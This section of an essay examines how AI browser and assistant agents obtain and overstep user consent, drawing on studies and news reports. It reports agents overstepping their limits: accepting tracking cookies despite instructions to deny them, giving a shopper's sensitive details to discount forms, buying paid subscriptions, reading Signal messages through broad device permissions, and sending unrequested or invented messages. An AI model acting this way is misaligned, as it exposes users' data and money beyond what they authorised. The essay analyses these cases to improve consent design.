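### Agreements the agent clicks through

Agents also agree to things on legitimate websites. To reach a price or an article, an agent may have to answer a cookie banner, which asks whether the site may track the visitor. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials in which a cookie banner blocked the page, using six models from 2024 and 2025 and varying the banner's design. With no instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they answered the banner. When told that they must deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4%.

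| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| No decline button | 100% | 46.7% |

The last row is the most troubling, because an agent that can't carry out an instruction could stop and ask. These rates exclude trials in which the agent never answered the banner, so the share of all visits that ended in acceptance was lower.

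Newer models probably follow a "deny all" instruction more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 1.8% of trials with this instruction, although Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted in 25.6%. Better models won't fix the 84.5% in the same way, because an agent with no instruction doesn't know what its user would choose.

One could reply that people also click "accept" without reading, so the agent only saves them the trouble. That is fair for someone who always accepts. But a person who always refuses would get the opposite of their usual choice and probably never find out. An agent also visits more sites. If it compares prices at 20 shops with blocking banners and accepts 84.5% of the time, the user has agreed to tracking by about 17 companies for one purchase. Saito and colleagues add that websites often bury the controls for reversing the choice, and that tracking systems may treat the click as permission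 even if it is legally invalid. (A later section covers the law.)

Commercial agents did better in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025). Four of the eight products tested accepted all cookies in at least one setting. Two of those, ChatGPT's agent and Claude Computer Use, did so only when the cookie banner hid the rest of the page until they answered. Claude for Chrome ignored or rejected the banners. Comet's ad blocker removed them, so the agent made no choice.

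The same study found that some agents gave away personal details for a discount. The researchers invented a shopper called Sarah, told the agents about her in an earlier chat, and asked for the cheapest shoes. One page already showed the price but offered a discount in return for information. Claude Computer Use and Director, an agent from Browserbase, gave such pages Sarah's email address, age, race and sexual orientation. Email addresses entered in discount forms often end up on marketing lists, so the agents may have signed Sarah up for advertising even though the task required no personal details.

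An agent can also commit its user to a paid contract. For *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl copied an Austrian newspaper's website and asked agents to find and enter a prize draw. The only draw required a paid subscription. Agents using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in all ten trials, and one using Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. The researchers had supplied made-up card details, which an agent could have taken as permission to pay. Still, a person who says "enter any competitions you find" is unlikely to expect to be charged for a newspaper subscription. The same models didn't subscribe just to read an article, so they seem to have paid because they treated payment as part of the task.

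These models are old, and the makers of current products have added checks for the more serious agreements. Google says Gemini may hand control to the user to accept terms of service, create an account or complete a payment. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from creating accounts or buying anything. None of the three studies measured how agents handle terms of service, so the evidence that these checks work comes mainly from the companies. Neither company lists cookie banners, where the studies found the most unreviewed agreements.

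Cookie choices are repetitive enough that users could settle them once. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that answers routine consent requests from the user's stored preferences, brings unclear or risky ones to the user, and records its reasons so they can be reviewed. A simpler option is Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends to every site to show that the user objects to the sale or sharing of their data. It doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but none of the eight products that Ukani and colleagues tested sent it.

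### Limiting what a signed-in agent can do

The strongest protection is to keep the agent logged out. OpenAI's cloud browser worked this way at launch, and it could still check whether restaurants had tables and compare flights. An agent that isn't signed in can't spend air miles or read old bills, but it can still accept cookies. It may also type private details into a form if it has them from a connected mailbox or an earlier chat. Logged-out browsing should be the default for research, but it doesn't work for tasks that require signing in.

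Per-site permission limits which websites the agent can use. In its current side panel, Claude's extension can offer "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". A user who allows only the utility company's site keeps the agent off their bank's site, but hasn't told it to read the bills without changing the contract. Like the "Allow Always" that Matt Robb chose for Marketplace messages, "Allow all for this website" covers actions of very different importance with one answer. Anthropic reduces this problem by having Claude still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

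These limits can loosen. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that Anthropic blocked Claude from sensitive sites such as banks. Anthropic now says that Claude asks before it opens a financial site. When Gemini's auto browse launched in January, users had to press the buy or post button themselves, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google now says that Gemini "may ask" users to take over for payments and aims to ask for confirmation before sending communications.

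Shorter sessions would help when users forget that an agent still has access to their accounts. In ChatGPT's settings, a user can sign the agent out by clearing the cloud browser's cookies for one site or all of them, but has to remember to do so. ChatGPT could instead offer to sign out when a task ends and keep the login only if the user asks. The user would then have to sign in again for each later task, which seems reasonable for a yearly comparison of energy plans but burdensome for a daily check of an inbox.

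Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A profile takes a few minutes to set up and has its own cookies, which gives a local agent the main advantage of a cloud browser. It doesn't limit what the agent can do on sites where the user signs in with that profile. A second account with fewer rights would limit this, and some business software offers one for an assistant or an accountant. Most consumer websites don't, so people who want an agent to read their electricity bill generally have to give it access to the whole account.

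Users can see what an agent did in its activity log, but only afterwards. Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited, and Claude's extension keeps a history of permissions. A list of sites doesn't show that the agent accepted tracking on 17 of them, so a useful log would also record each agreement and each form the agent submitted. Users have more need of this detail because Google and Anthropic both say that users are responsible for what the agent does, which Google says includes unexpected purchases.

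The website's own records may be less helpful, since they can attribute everything the agent does to the account holder. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests so that a site can verify they come from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A utility company could use that signature to let the agent read bills but require the account holder to change the contract, which would limit the agent's access much as a connector's scope does. However, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself as AI, so for now, identifying itself may only get an agent blocked. A later section discusses this conflict and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

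## What users are told in setup screens, defaults and release notes

People mostly learn from setup screens, and later from the settings page and release notes, what an agent can access. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation of Muse showed how much users can miss there, even those who work for the company that makes the agent.

### The Signal reminder

Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they hadn't wanted. One employee was using Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she definitely hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't "recall being asked about this". A colleague replied that Muse had also surprised him with chats about apps he hadn't connected, and that he then found it had default permission to read push notifications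 on Android phones.

Paul described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what had happened. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it succeeded on an Android phone and a Mac. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, adds that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

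| Device | How Muse got the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Permission to read notifications | Muse read the messages |
| Mac | Accessibility and screenshot tools | Muse read the messages |
| iPhone | None | The requests failed |

Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that the tests don't show that Muse broke Signal's encryption. Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, where it has to be readable. Android often shows the start of the message in a notification, and any app with notification access receives a copy of that text. On a Mac, accessibility tools let one program read and operate another program's windows, which screen readers for blind people need to do. iPhones are stricter. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) explains that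 Apple "sandboxes" apps on iPhones and iPads, keeping each app separate from the others.

When Muse launched, Meta said people choose which apps it connects to and can revoke that access at any time. But on the Android phone and the Mac, Muse bypassed Meta's Connector tool and used permissions from its initial setup. A careful user could check the list of connected apps, see that Signal wasn't on it, and wrongly conclude that Muse couldn't read their Signal messages.

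The employee hadn't asked Muse to read Signal, but the testers did, so their results show that Muse could reach the messages. The only evidence that it did so unprompted comes from employees' posts.

### What the employees had agreed to

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Paul that these were isolated incidents and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, reports a fuller reply. Meta said that Android users have to opt in before any app, not just Muse, can read their notifications, and that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this on a settings screen. Meta added that its employees' versions of Muse differ from the public's and have some functions that aren't available elsewhere.

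This and the colleague's report that notification access was on by default could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Android normally keeps notification access off until the user turns it on in the phone's settings, but an app's setup process can take the user to that switch as one step among several, so that most people who finish the setup end up with it on. The company could fairly call this an opt-in even if a user could fairly call it a default. The employees' version may also have behaved differently, or the woman who got the reminder may have agreed and forgotten, which is consistent with what she said. The published accounts don't show the screen she saw.

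If she did turn on the switch, she allowed Muse to read notifications but apparently didn't realise that these would include her sister's messages. In its reply, Meta addressed who turned on the permission but said little about what they thought it covered. Waldvogel quotes the Reuters investigation, which concluded that Meta interprets its users' permissions broadly and noted that this has long brought the company criticism and large fines.

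In another post, an employee said he was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it also gave him the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that he was seeing someone else's money. Others said they received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. One reported that Muse had offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in a conversation that wasn't theirs.

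Meta says that many of these messages were hallucinations, or text the model made up, and that it has already dealt with them. In early November, a member of its Superintelligence team told employees that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that Muse appeared to invent messages in response, often about money or safety. This is plausible because a language model can easily produce a realistic bank balance without access to a real one. Ma reports that the random messages were confirmed hallucinations, but Paul couldn't establish whether the figures were invented or belonged to other users. Meta could check the figures against its own records, which outsiders can't see.

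Hallucination explains the Signal reminder less well, because the testers showed that Muse could read such messages. Some questions about consent also remain even if Muse invented the bank balances. Nobody's data leaked in that case, but Muse sent the messages about them because Meta had instructed it to start conversations, and a user might reasonably expect a setup screen to mention that too.

### A columnist's Mac messages

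Meta had faced a similar dispute in September, when Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., wrote that Muse had read the private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied it. Heer (2026) reports in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that, according to Meta, Muse can read those messages only if the user gives it Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens almost every file on the computer, and turns on Muse's Messages connector. Aten says he explicitly declined the connector and later found Messages enabled in Muse's settings. He also implies that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again.

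Software developers tested the macOS permissions involved. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to a Mac app that didn't have Full Disk Access. macOS stopped the app from reading the Messages database. When Reece tried to reach the database through another app that did have the permission, macOS displayed a request that Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the incident, concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

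Aten probably did, then, but the tests don't show why the Messages connector was on, which depends on Meta's software. Muse may have enabled it after he declined, or he may have misread a screen, which would make his case much like that of the employee with the Signal reminder. The main evidence that he refused is his own account, which Heer found confusing.

Heer also notes that if Muse could still read the messages after Aten had turned Full Disk Access off, macOS might have a security flaw. A simpler possibility is that Muse kept answering from its own copy of the database, which Aten said it had uploaded.

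Muse's explanation that it had read Aten's notifications added to the confusion, and Reece considers that explanation a hallucination. So users can't reliably find out which permission an agent used by asking the agent. They can't look it up either, because macOS has no way to show what an app did with Full Disk Access, according to *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026). A record of each time Muse opened the Messages database, and the permission it relied on, would probably have settled much of the dispute.

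### How Apple and Signal responded

On 2 October, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Gruber (2026) quotes the announcement in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*. Apple said the permission exists to let backup apps work, but that some developers, whom it didn't name, were using it in ways that could expose people's mail, messages and browsing history "without users’ full knowledge and understanding".

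Tsai's complaints suggest that Apple's design was partly to blame. Tsai makes a spam filter that needs to read mail, but the permission it has to request, Full Disk Access, also opens the user's messages and browser history. An app that needs someone's contacts can trigger a standard request that includes the reason. Full Disk Access has no such request, so each developer writes instructions for finding a switch deep in System Settings, and users learn only what the developer chooses to explain.

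Apple published details of changes to Mac permissions on 16 November. *Apple reformula controles de segurança do Mac com avanço dos agentes* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Apple was splitting one of the Mac's main permissions in two and adding warnings. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) describes app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple also restricted the accessibility route, so Muse may no longer be able to read Signal that way on an updated Mac.

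The narrower permissions will probably help more than the warnings. If someone can let an agent read their mail but not their messages, they can choose what they want. A sterner warning on an all-or-nothing permission leaves them with the same poor choice, and people who want the agent to work will probably click through it.

Heer worries that Apple will hold other companies' agents to rules that it doesn't apply to its own assistant. In the current macOS, Siri and Apple Intelligence can access an app unless the user excludes it, whereas the user has to opt in before Muse can read something on the same computer. Apple may deserve more trust than Meta, but a user who never opens the settings page has made no choice about Siri's access.

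Signal now restricts screenshots by default on supported iPhones and Android phones to keep AI assistants from reading chats, but acknowledges that this can't block every way of accessing them (International Business Times' *Signal Blocks Screenshots by Default to Stop Siri and Gemini AI Agents* (2026)). The restriction wouldn't have blocked the method Muse used on Android, which relied on notifications. Users can block that method by setting Signal to hide message text in notifications, but then they can't see message previews either.

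### How an old permission comes to cover new acts

When a user lets an app read notifications, the phone stores that permission under the app's name. Each time the app requests notifications, the phone checks only for the stored permission, not how the app will use them. When the maker updates the app, its name stays the same, so the permission remains in place.

Suppose someone lets an agent read notifications in March so that it can silence them during meetings. In June the maker adds a daily list of unanswered messages, and in September it adds suggested replies. The agent now reads the content of the user's private conversations, although the user's only decision was about silencing notifications. The phone never shows another permission prompt, because the new features use the same notification access.

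Meta ran into this problem with Muse Image, an image generator it launched in July 2026. One feature let anyone make AI pictures of a person from the photos on their public Instagram account. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) explains that Meta enabled the feature by default for public accounts, so people had to opt out. Many of them had presumably made their accounts public so that others could look at their photos. Meta withdrew the feature after three days.

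An agent can also start using an old permission in a new way without an app update. When a user asks about a message, for example, it may find the answer in notifications it already had permission to read. Muse may have started reading Signal messages this way, since it used general tools and apparently no Signal connector. If so, Meta never decided to add a feature for reading Signal and would not have thought to announce one.

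Connectors handle change better than device permissions do because they have access scopes. Anthropic's write tools for Microsoft 365 needed new consent from an administrator, and Anthropic couldn't skip this because Microsoft's servers enforce the scope. Device permissions such as notification access or screen recording are so broad that the maker rarely has to request wider ones.

Data can be put to new uses in the same way. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* notes that, by default, Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse. Users can turn this off, but someone who connects a mailbox to get help with email probably isn't thinking about training.

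### OpenAI's release note on signed-in browsing

In its release notes of 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced signed-in browsing for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which until then could use only public pages. The notes are on OpenAI's help site, and people can use ChatGPT for years without opening them. Reading them doesn't involve agreeing to anything.

On its own, the release note was a weak disclosure of a large change. But OpenAI's design didn't depend on it, because users who never read release notes still have to fill in the sign-in form. In effect, OpenAI asks for permission again when the new ability is first used, and separately for each site. That is much better than what happened to the Meta employee, whose phone had no reason to show her a prompt when Muse first read a Signal notification.

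The sign-in form is less effective as consent to what happens later, because one password entry can cover visits the user hasn't thought of yet. Signing in may also extend what earlier approvals cover. Someone who allowed ChatGPT to open a shop's website in July was allowing it to read public pages. If that approval still counts after they sign in, it also covers their order history. The form would be the best place to explain both points, because everyone who signs in sees it.

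### Whether people read notices

Studies have found that people pay little attention to terms, permission lists and cookie banners. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it using a "quick join" option, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

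People spending their own money read terms no more carefully than students signing up for a study. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. OpenAI's release notes probably reach a larger share of users, since enthusiasts follow them and journalists repeat them, but that share could be many times larger and still leave most users uninformed.

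A short list on the screen gets more attention than a linked document. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory to study the list of permissions that Android then showed before a user installed an app. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A Muse user may similarly see the words "notification access" and not realise that this access includes private messages.

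Cookie banners are harder to overlook, but their design strongly affects what people choose. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the banner that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. The banner's position, the number of choices and the preselected options all changed how visitors responded. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow tracking by other companies if the site preselected nothing and asked about each purpose separately.

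*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met its reading of the minimum requirements of European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect was large and consistent with the German results. Companies choose the layout of an agent's setup screens, so a high acceptance rate there is poor evidence that users want to grant the permission.

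None of these studies involved agents. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which people who had written their own rules often approved actions that they had said the agent should never take. Yan tested them within minutes of those answers, but the Meta employee couldn't recall what she had allowed during a setup that may have been weeks earlier. A study of what users remember after that long would be more useful than another on whether they read the terms.

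Wijesekera and colleagues studied something close to this with ordinary apps in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015). They gave 36 people phones that recorded how apps used their permissions, and interviewed them after a week. At least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one use, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the uses. The apps already had permission, but people objected when they saw what the apps had done with it.

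### Asking at first use

Android now asks for many permissions when an app first needs them, instead of before installation. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné et al., 2017) followed 157 people over six weeks. They granted 84% of these requests and were comfortable with 90% of the ones they granted. One of their main reasons for granting or refusing a request was whether they expected the app to need the permission. So people do seem to weigh requests that arrive during a task, and agents could ask for permission in the same way. Muse, for example, could have asked the first time it was about to use text from Signal.

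First use can be unrepresentative, however. Someone might say yes when they want a summary of a noisy group chat, and the same answer would later cover a sister's messages. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granting Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 phone users and found that software that took the circumstances into account predicted their wishes correctly 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as asking only at first use. But the user then depends on a model's guess, a weakness shared by automated reviewers.

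Macs can also grant an app access without a prompt. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains that when a person saves a document through the normal Save window, macOS treats this as permission for the app to write to that folder. Saving the file shows what the user wants. By this standard, Muse could read a Signal message when its user asked it to, as the testers did, but not to compose an unrequested reminder. Background work often involves no such action because the user isn't there, so an agent that watches messages all day would still have to ask for permission.

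A simpler rule would have prevented the reminder. Meta could treat the list of connected apps as a limit on everything Muse does, including what it reads through notifications and screenshots. If Signal weren't on the list, the software around Muse would remove Signal notifications before they reached the model. Filtering notifications is easy because they arrive with the name of the app that sent them. Screenshots are harder to filter, since a chat may be visible while the agent is working in another window.

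### Asking again when something changes

A maker that changes its agent every week can't ask users to approve every change without causing approval fatigue. Most changes, such as a faster summary or a new button, don't need a new request because the user's earlier answer still applies. A new request makes sense when the agent gains access to another kind of data, moves from reading to writing, or starts keeping access for longer. If an agent had 40 changes in a year and four were of this kind, the user would see four extra prompts.

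The old limits should apply until the user answers. If the new ability is on by default and users can only opt out, people who miss the notice will have it on, and the studies above suggest that most people will miss it. The company also still decides which changes require a new request, and it has a commercial reason to treat its new features as minor. Operating systems and mail services are better placed to require one, as Microsoft did with Anthropic's write tools, because they don't depend on the agent's maker to identify the change.

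### Permissions that expire

An expiry date helps with permissions that people have forgotten. Android removes permissions from apps that a person hasn't used for a few months. That rule does little to limit a background agent, which may be in use every day even if the user needed one of its permissions only once. Each of an agent's permissions should expire a set time after the user last relied on it, or after they granted it.

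How often to ask depends on how carefully people answer. Suppose a user stops wanting a permission at some random moment, the system asks them to renew it every T months, and they refuse an unwanted renewal with probability q. On average the next request comes after T/2 months. If they renew by mistake, the permission lasts another T months, and this happens (1 − q)/q times on average. The unwanted permission therefore lasts for

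**T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q months**

| Renewal | Prompts a year for ten permissions | Careful user (q = 0.8) | Distracted user (q = 0.3) | User who barely looks (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 120 | 0.75 months | 2.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Every three months | 40 | 2.25 months | 8.5 months | 28.5 months |
| Yearly | 10 | 9 months | 34 months | 114 months |

Asking users to renew permissions more often helps if they stay equally attentive. But if 120 prompts a year make a careful user distracted, an unwanted permission lasts 2.8 months with monthly renewal, compared with 2.25 months for a user who gets 40 prompts a year and stays careful. Apple ran into this problem in 2024, when test versions of macOS asked people every week whether apps could keep recording their screens. It changed the interval to a month after complaints.

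Meta could avoid many of these prompts by using the task and time limits that Muse already offers. Meta executives told Axios they were mindful of people approving requests reflexively. If setup preselected "for this task", a forgotten permission would expire when the task ended, without the user having to notice a prompt.

Permissions that end without a prompt can interrupt something the user still wants. If the permission is for reading Signal notifications, the worst result would probably be a missing reminder, and the user could turn the permission back on. But a user whose agent pays the rent might not learn that the permission had lapsed until the landlord told them about a missed payment.

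## Whether a buried opt-in is meaningful consent

The Meta employee who got the Signal reminder may have turned on notification access herself. Whether that counts as consent to having her sister's messages read depends on what she thought she was allowing, and on whether people can validly agree to a class of actions without knowing what those actions will be.

### What consent does

Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise be a wrong. The legal article *Contentment is not consent* uses the example of surgery, where an incision is a battery unless the patient has agreed to it, in which case the same incision is permissible. Likewise, a company that reads someone's mail is intruding unless that person asked it to, in which case it is providing a service.

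Consent also shifts responsibility. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, explain that people who authorise an act transfer the authority to carry it out and take on some responsibility for it. Google and Anthropic tell users that the user is responsible for what a browser agent does, which is much easier to defend if the user really authorised it.

Faden and Beauchamp found that "informed consent" had two meanings in medicine. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits a proposal they understand well enough, without being controlled by anyone else. The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. They kept the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but accepted that autonomous authorisation could also describe hiring an agent or authorising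 a repair.

Informed authorisation and legally effective consent can each exist without the other. In one example, a well-informed 19-year-old agrees to give her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't legally effective. Under a North Carolina statute, a patient could give effective consent without informed authorisation, because a signed form was treated as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't.

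A setting that is switched on counts as consent under the phone's rules, but it is poor evidence of authorisation. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes building a system for a consumer technology company to record exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood them.

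Faden and Beauchamp use autonomous authorisation as the standard for judging consent rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer that aren't real. A setup screen that records permission from people who misunderstood it accepts authorisations that aren't real. An agent that refuses to send an email its user has just dictated, because a box is unticked, rejects a real one. Companies probably work harder to avoid refusals, since a blocked user complains at once and a user who misunderstood a screen may never find out.

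### Waiving one claim and keeping the rest

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill doubt that respect for autonomy explains why consent matters. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of their book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, summarises their alternative, which is that people who consent waive particular obligations others owe them, such as the obligation not to cut them open. A patient waives far more by consenting to heart surgery than to a pulse check, so surgery needs a higher standard of consent.

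On this view, someone who lets an agent read their mail waives the claim that the company stay out of their mailbox, but keeps the claims that nobody write in their name or spend their money. If they later let the agent send replies, they waive the claim about writing in their name, but keep the claim that the replies be honest and competent. Similarly, a patient who agrees to surgery hasn't agreed to careless surgery. So Matt Robb could object to the false "Yep I'm here!" no matter which replies he had allowed.

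The waiver covers only what the person understood. O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* gives the example of Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and then learned that doctors had removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill argues that the parents were right to say they hadn't consented. People consent to an act as it is described to them, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies or the act causes. Similarly, the employee's notifications included her sister's messages, but she didn't agree to have those messages read by agreeing to "notification access" unless she realized that it included them.

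This argument could rule out all consent, because every description leaves something out. O'Neill accepts that descriptions are incomplete and concludes that more specific consent isn't always better, since people given a form with dozens of boxes learn to tick them without thinking. O'Neill would give people a little accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. So a user who didn't approve an agent's exact words may still have consented.

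### Access, kinds of action and particular actions

Disputes about agents often fail to distinguish consent to access, consent to a kind of action, and consent to one particular action on stated terms. When Robb put Muse in charge of selling his keyboard, he gave it access to Marketplace. When he chose "Allow Always", he permitted a kind of action, sending replies. He never agreed to the particular sale, at the price Muse had accepted and with pickup at his building that evening. Meta's finding of "no breach of privacy controls" concerns the access and the replies, but Robb complained about the sale.

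Consenting to an agent's access implies very little about which actions the user has consented to, just as giving a neighbour a key to water the plants doesn't give them permission to hold a party. Consent to an action implies more about access. Someone who tells an agent to send a particular email has presumably allowed the access it needs to do that, but they haven't allowed it to keep that access next month.

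*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, supports this distinction. Participants cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

Access may need to be divided into separate permissions. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents with a long memory of one person's life, proposes that consent specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. By that standard, permission to read a calendar entry for a cancer clinic wouldn't include permission to infer a diagnosis and store it. A connector's access scope can't express this distinction because, as Kadaboina points out, scopes only define whether something is permitted, not under what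 conditions.

### Five conditions

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) lists what consent to data processing has traditionally required: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a real way to withdraw. It argues that AI systems strain all of these requirements, partly because nobody can predict their outputs well. The five requirements cover most of what matters for consent to background agents.

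To consent, the user has to do something that expresses permission. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill warns that if silence counts as consent, people consent to everything they don't protest against, including things they never noticed. Silence can count as consent where everyone understands it that way, but few people think they are agreeing to something when they leave an app's release notes unopened.

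**Information.** The user must understand what the agent will be able to do and the main ways it could go wrong. They don't need to know how the model works. A user who already knows the facts, as a doctor who becomes a patient may, doesn't need a disclosure.

A permission should be **specific**, meaning that the user can tell beforehand whether it covers an action. "Allow all actions" passes this test despite being very broad, because the user can see that it covers everything the app supports. "Allow low-risk actions" is narrower but less specific, because the user can't tell exactly which actions it covers.

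Consent must be voluntary, which means nobody forces or manipulates the user into agreeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they consent. If an agent works less well because the user withholds a permission it needs, that isn't a threat in this sense.

The user must be able to revoke the permission for future actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, who noted that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent working on it may continue anyway.

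These conditions don't apply equally to every action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for careful consent grows with an intervention's risk, its impact and how private a matter it touches, so a nurse needn't give a long explanation before a routine blood draw. A release note that is enough for a faster mail summary would be a poor basis for reading private messages.

### The case for standing permission

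People have always delegated whole classes of acts. An executive lets a secretary answer routine letters, a traveller asks a travel agent to find a reasonable fare, and a person who expects to fall ill gives a relative power of attorney. None of them reviews each letter, fare or bank transfer first, yet almost everyone thinks they have consented. *Delegation Rights* (2026) extends this to software. An agent's authority derives from its user's, so the question is whether people may have a machine do what they may do by hand. Faden and Beauchamp even allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment.

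Constant prompts would also undermine consent. One person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. At five seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take 83 minutes. Jenkins and colleagues expect that people would soon agree out of habit, as they do with cookie banners. A user who thinks once about a standing permission may therefore consent more fully than one who approves every action by habit.

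Finally, adults may accept risks for convenience. Someone can knowingly prefer sending an occasional clumsy reply to spending an hour a day on email, and a company that insisted on protecting them would be overriding their choice. The legal scholar Daniel Solove takes this objection seriously in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013), where he argues that privacy consent is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic rules deny people the chance to choose.

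These are good arguments for standing permissions, but much weaker ones for buried permissions. The secretary's employer knows they have hired a secretary. People generally sign a power of attorney as a separate document whose whole purpose is to delegate, not as the fourth step in installing an app. Fatigue is a reason to ask less often, but a company that asks only once has more reason to ask clearly.

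South describes several ways to ask users for approval less often without hiding the choice. A user could approve an intent, such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", which the system turns into a set of narrow permissions. The system could also set a budget and interrupt only for unusual requests. Or it could let an agent perform a fixed number of operations before its permission runs out, which limits the damage if a withdrawal of permission arrives late. Jenkins and colleagues suggest asking when an agent departs from its expected path, but say that where to set the threshold is still an open question.

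The argument from risk works only if users know how large the risk is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unreviewed actions a month and one in 500 is unwanted. Its user can expect about two unwanted actions, and could reasonably accept that without knowing which two. But if the true rate were one in 50, the user should expect about 20. Agent makers haven't published rates like these for ordinary use, so a user who accepts the risk is mostly guessing its size. A user also can't accept risks on behalf of the people who receive the agent's messages.

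### The case against it

A user can't foresee what the agent will do, because the agent chooses its own steps toward the goal. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a restaurant. It may send the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a table, and then try another restaurant that the user would have preferred anyway. The first restaurant keeps the address. The user would probably have agreed to share the address with whichever restaurant accepted the booking, but never considered that failed attempts could share it too.

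Employers can't foresee a secretary's every step either, as a defender of standing permission could point out, but they can usually predict the limits of what a secretary will do. A secretary asked to "handle my mail" knows this doesn't include resigning on the employer's behalf, and would call before doing anything strange. The secretary also has duties of loyalty and care, a reputation to protect, and a job to lose. Those duties and that shared understanding make it sensible to give a person a vague instruction.

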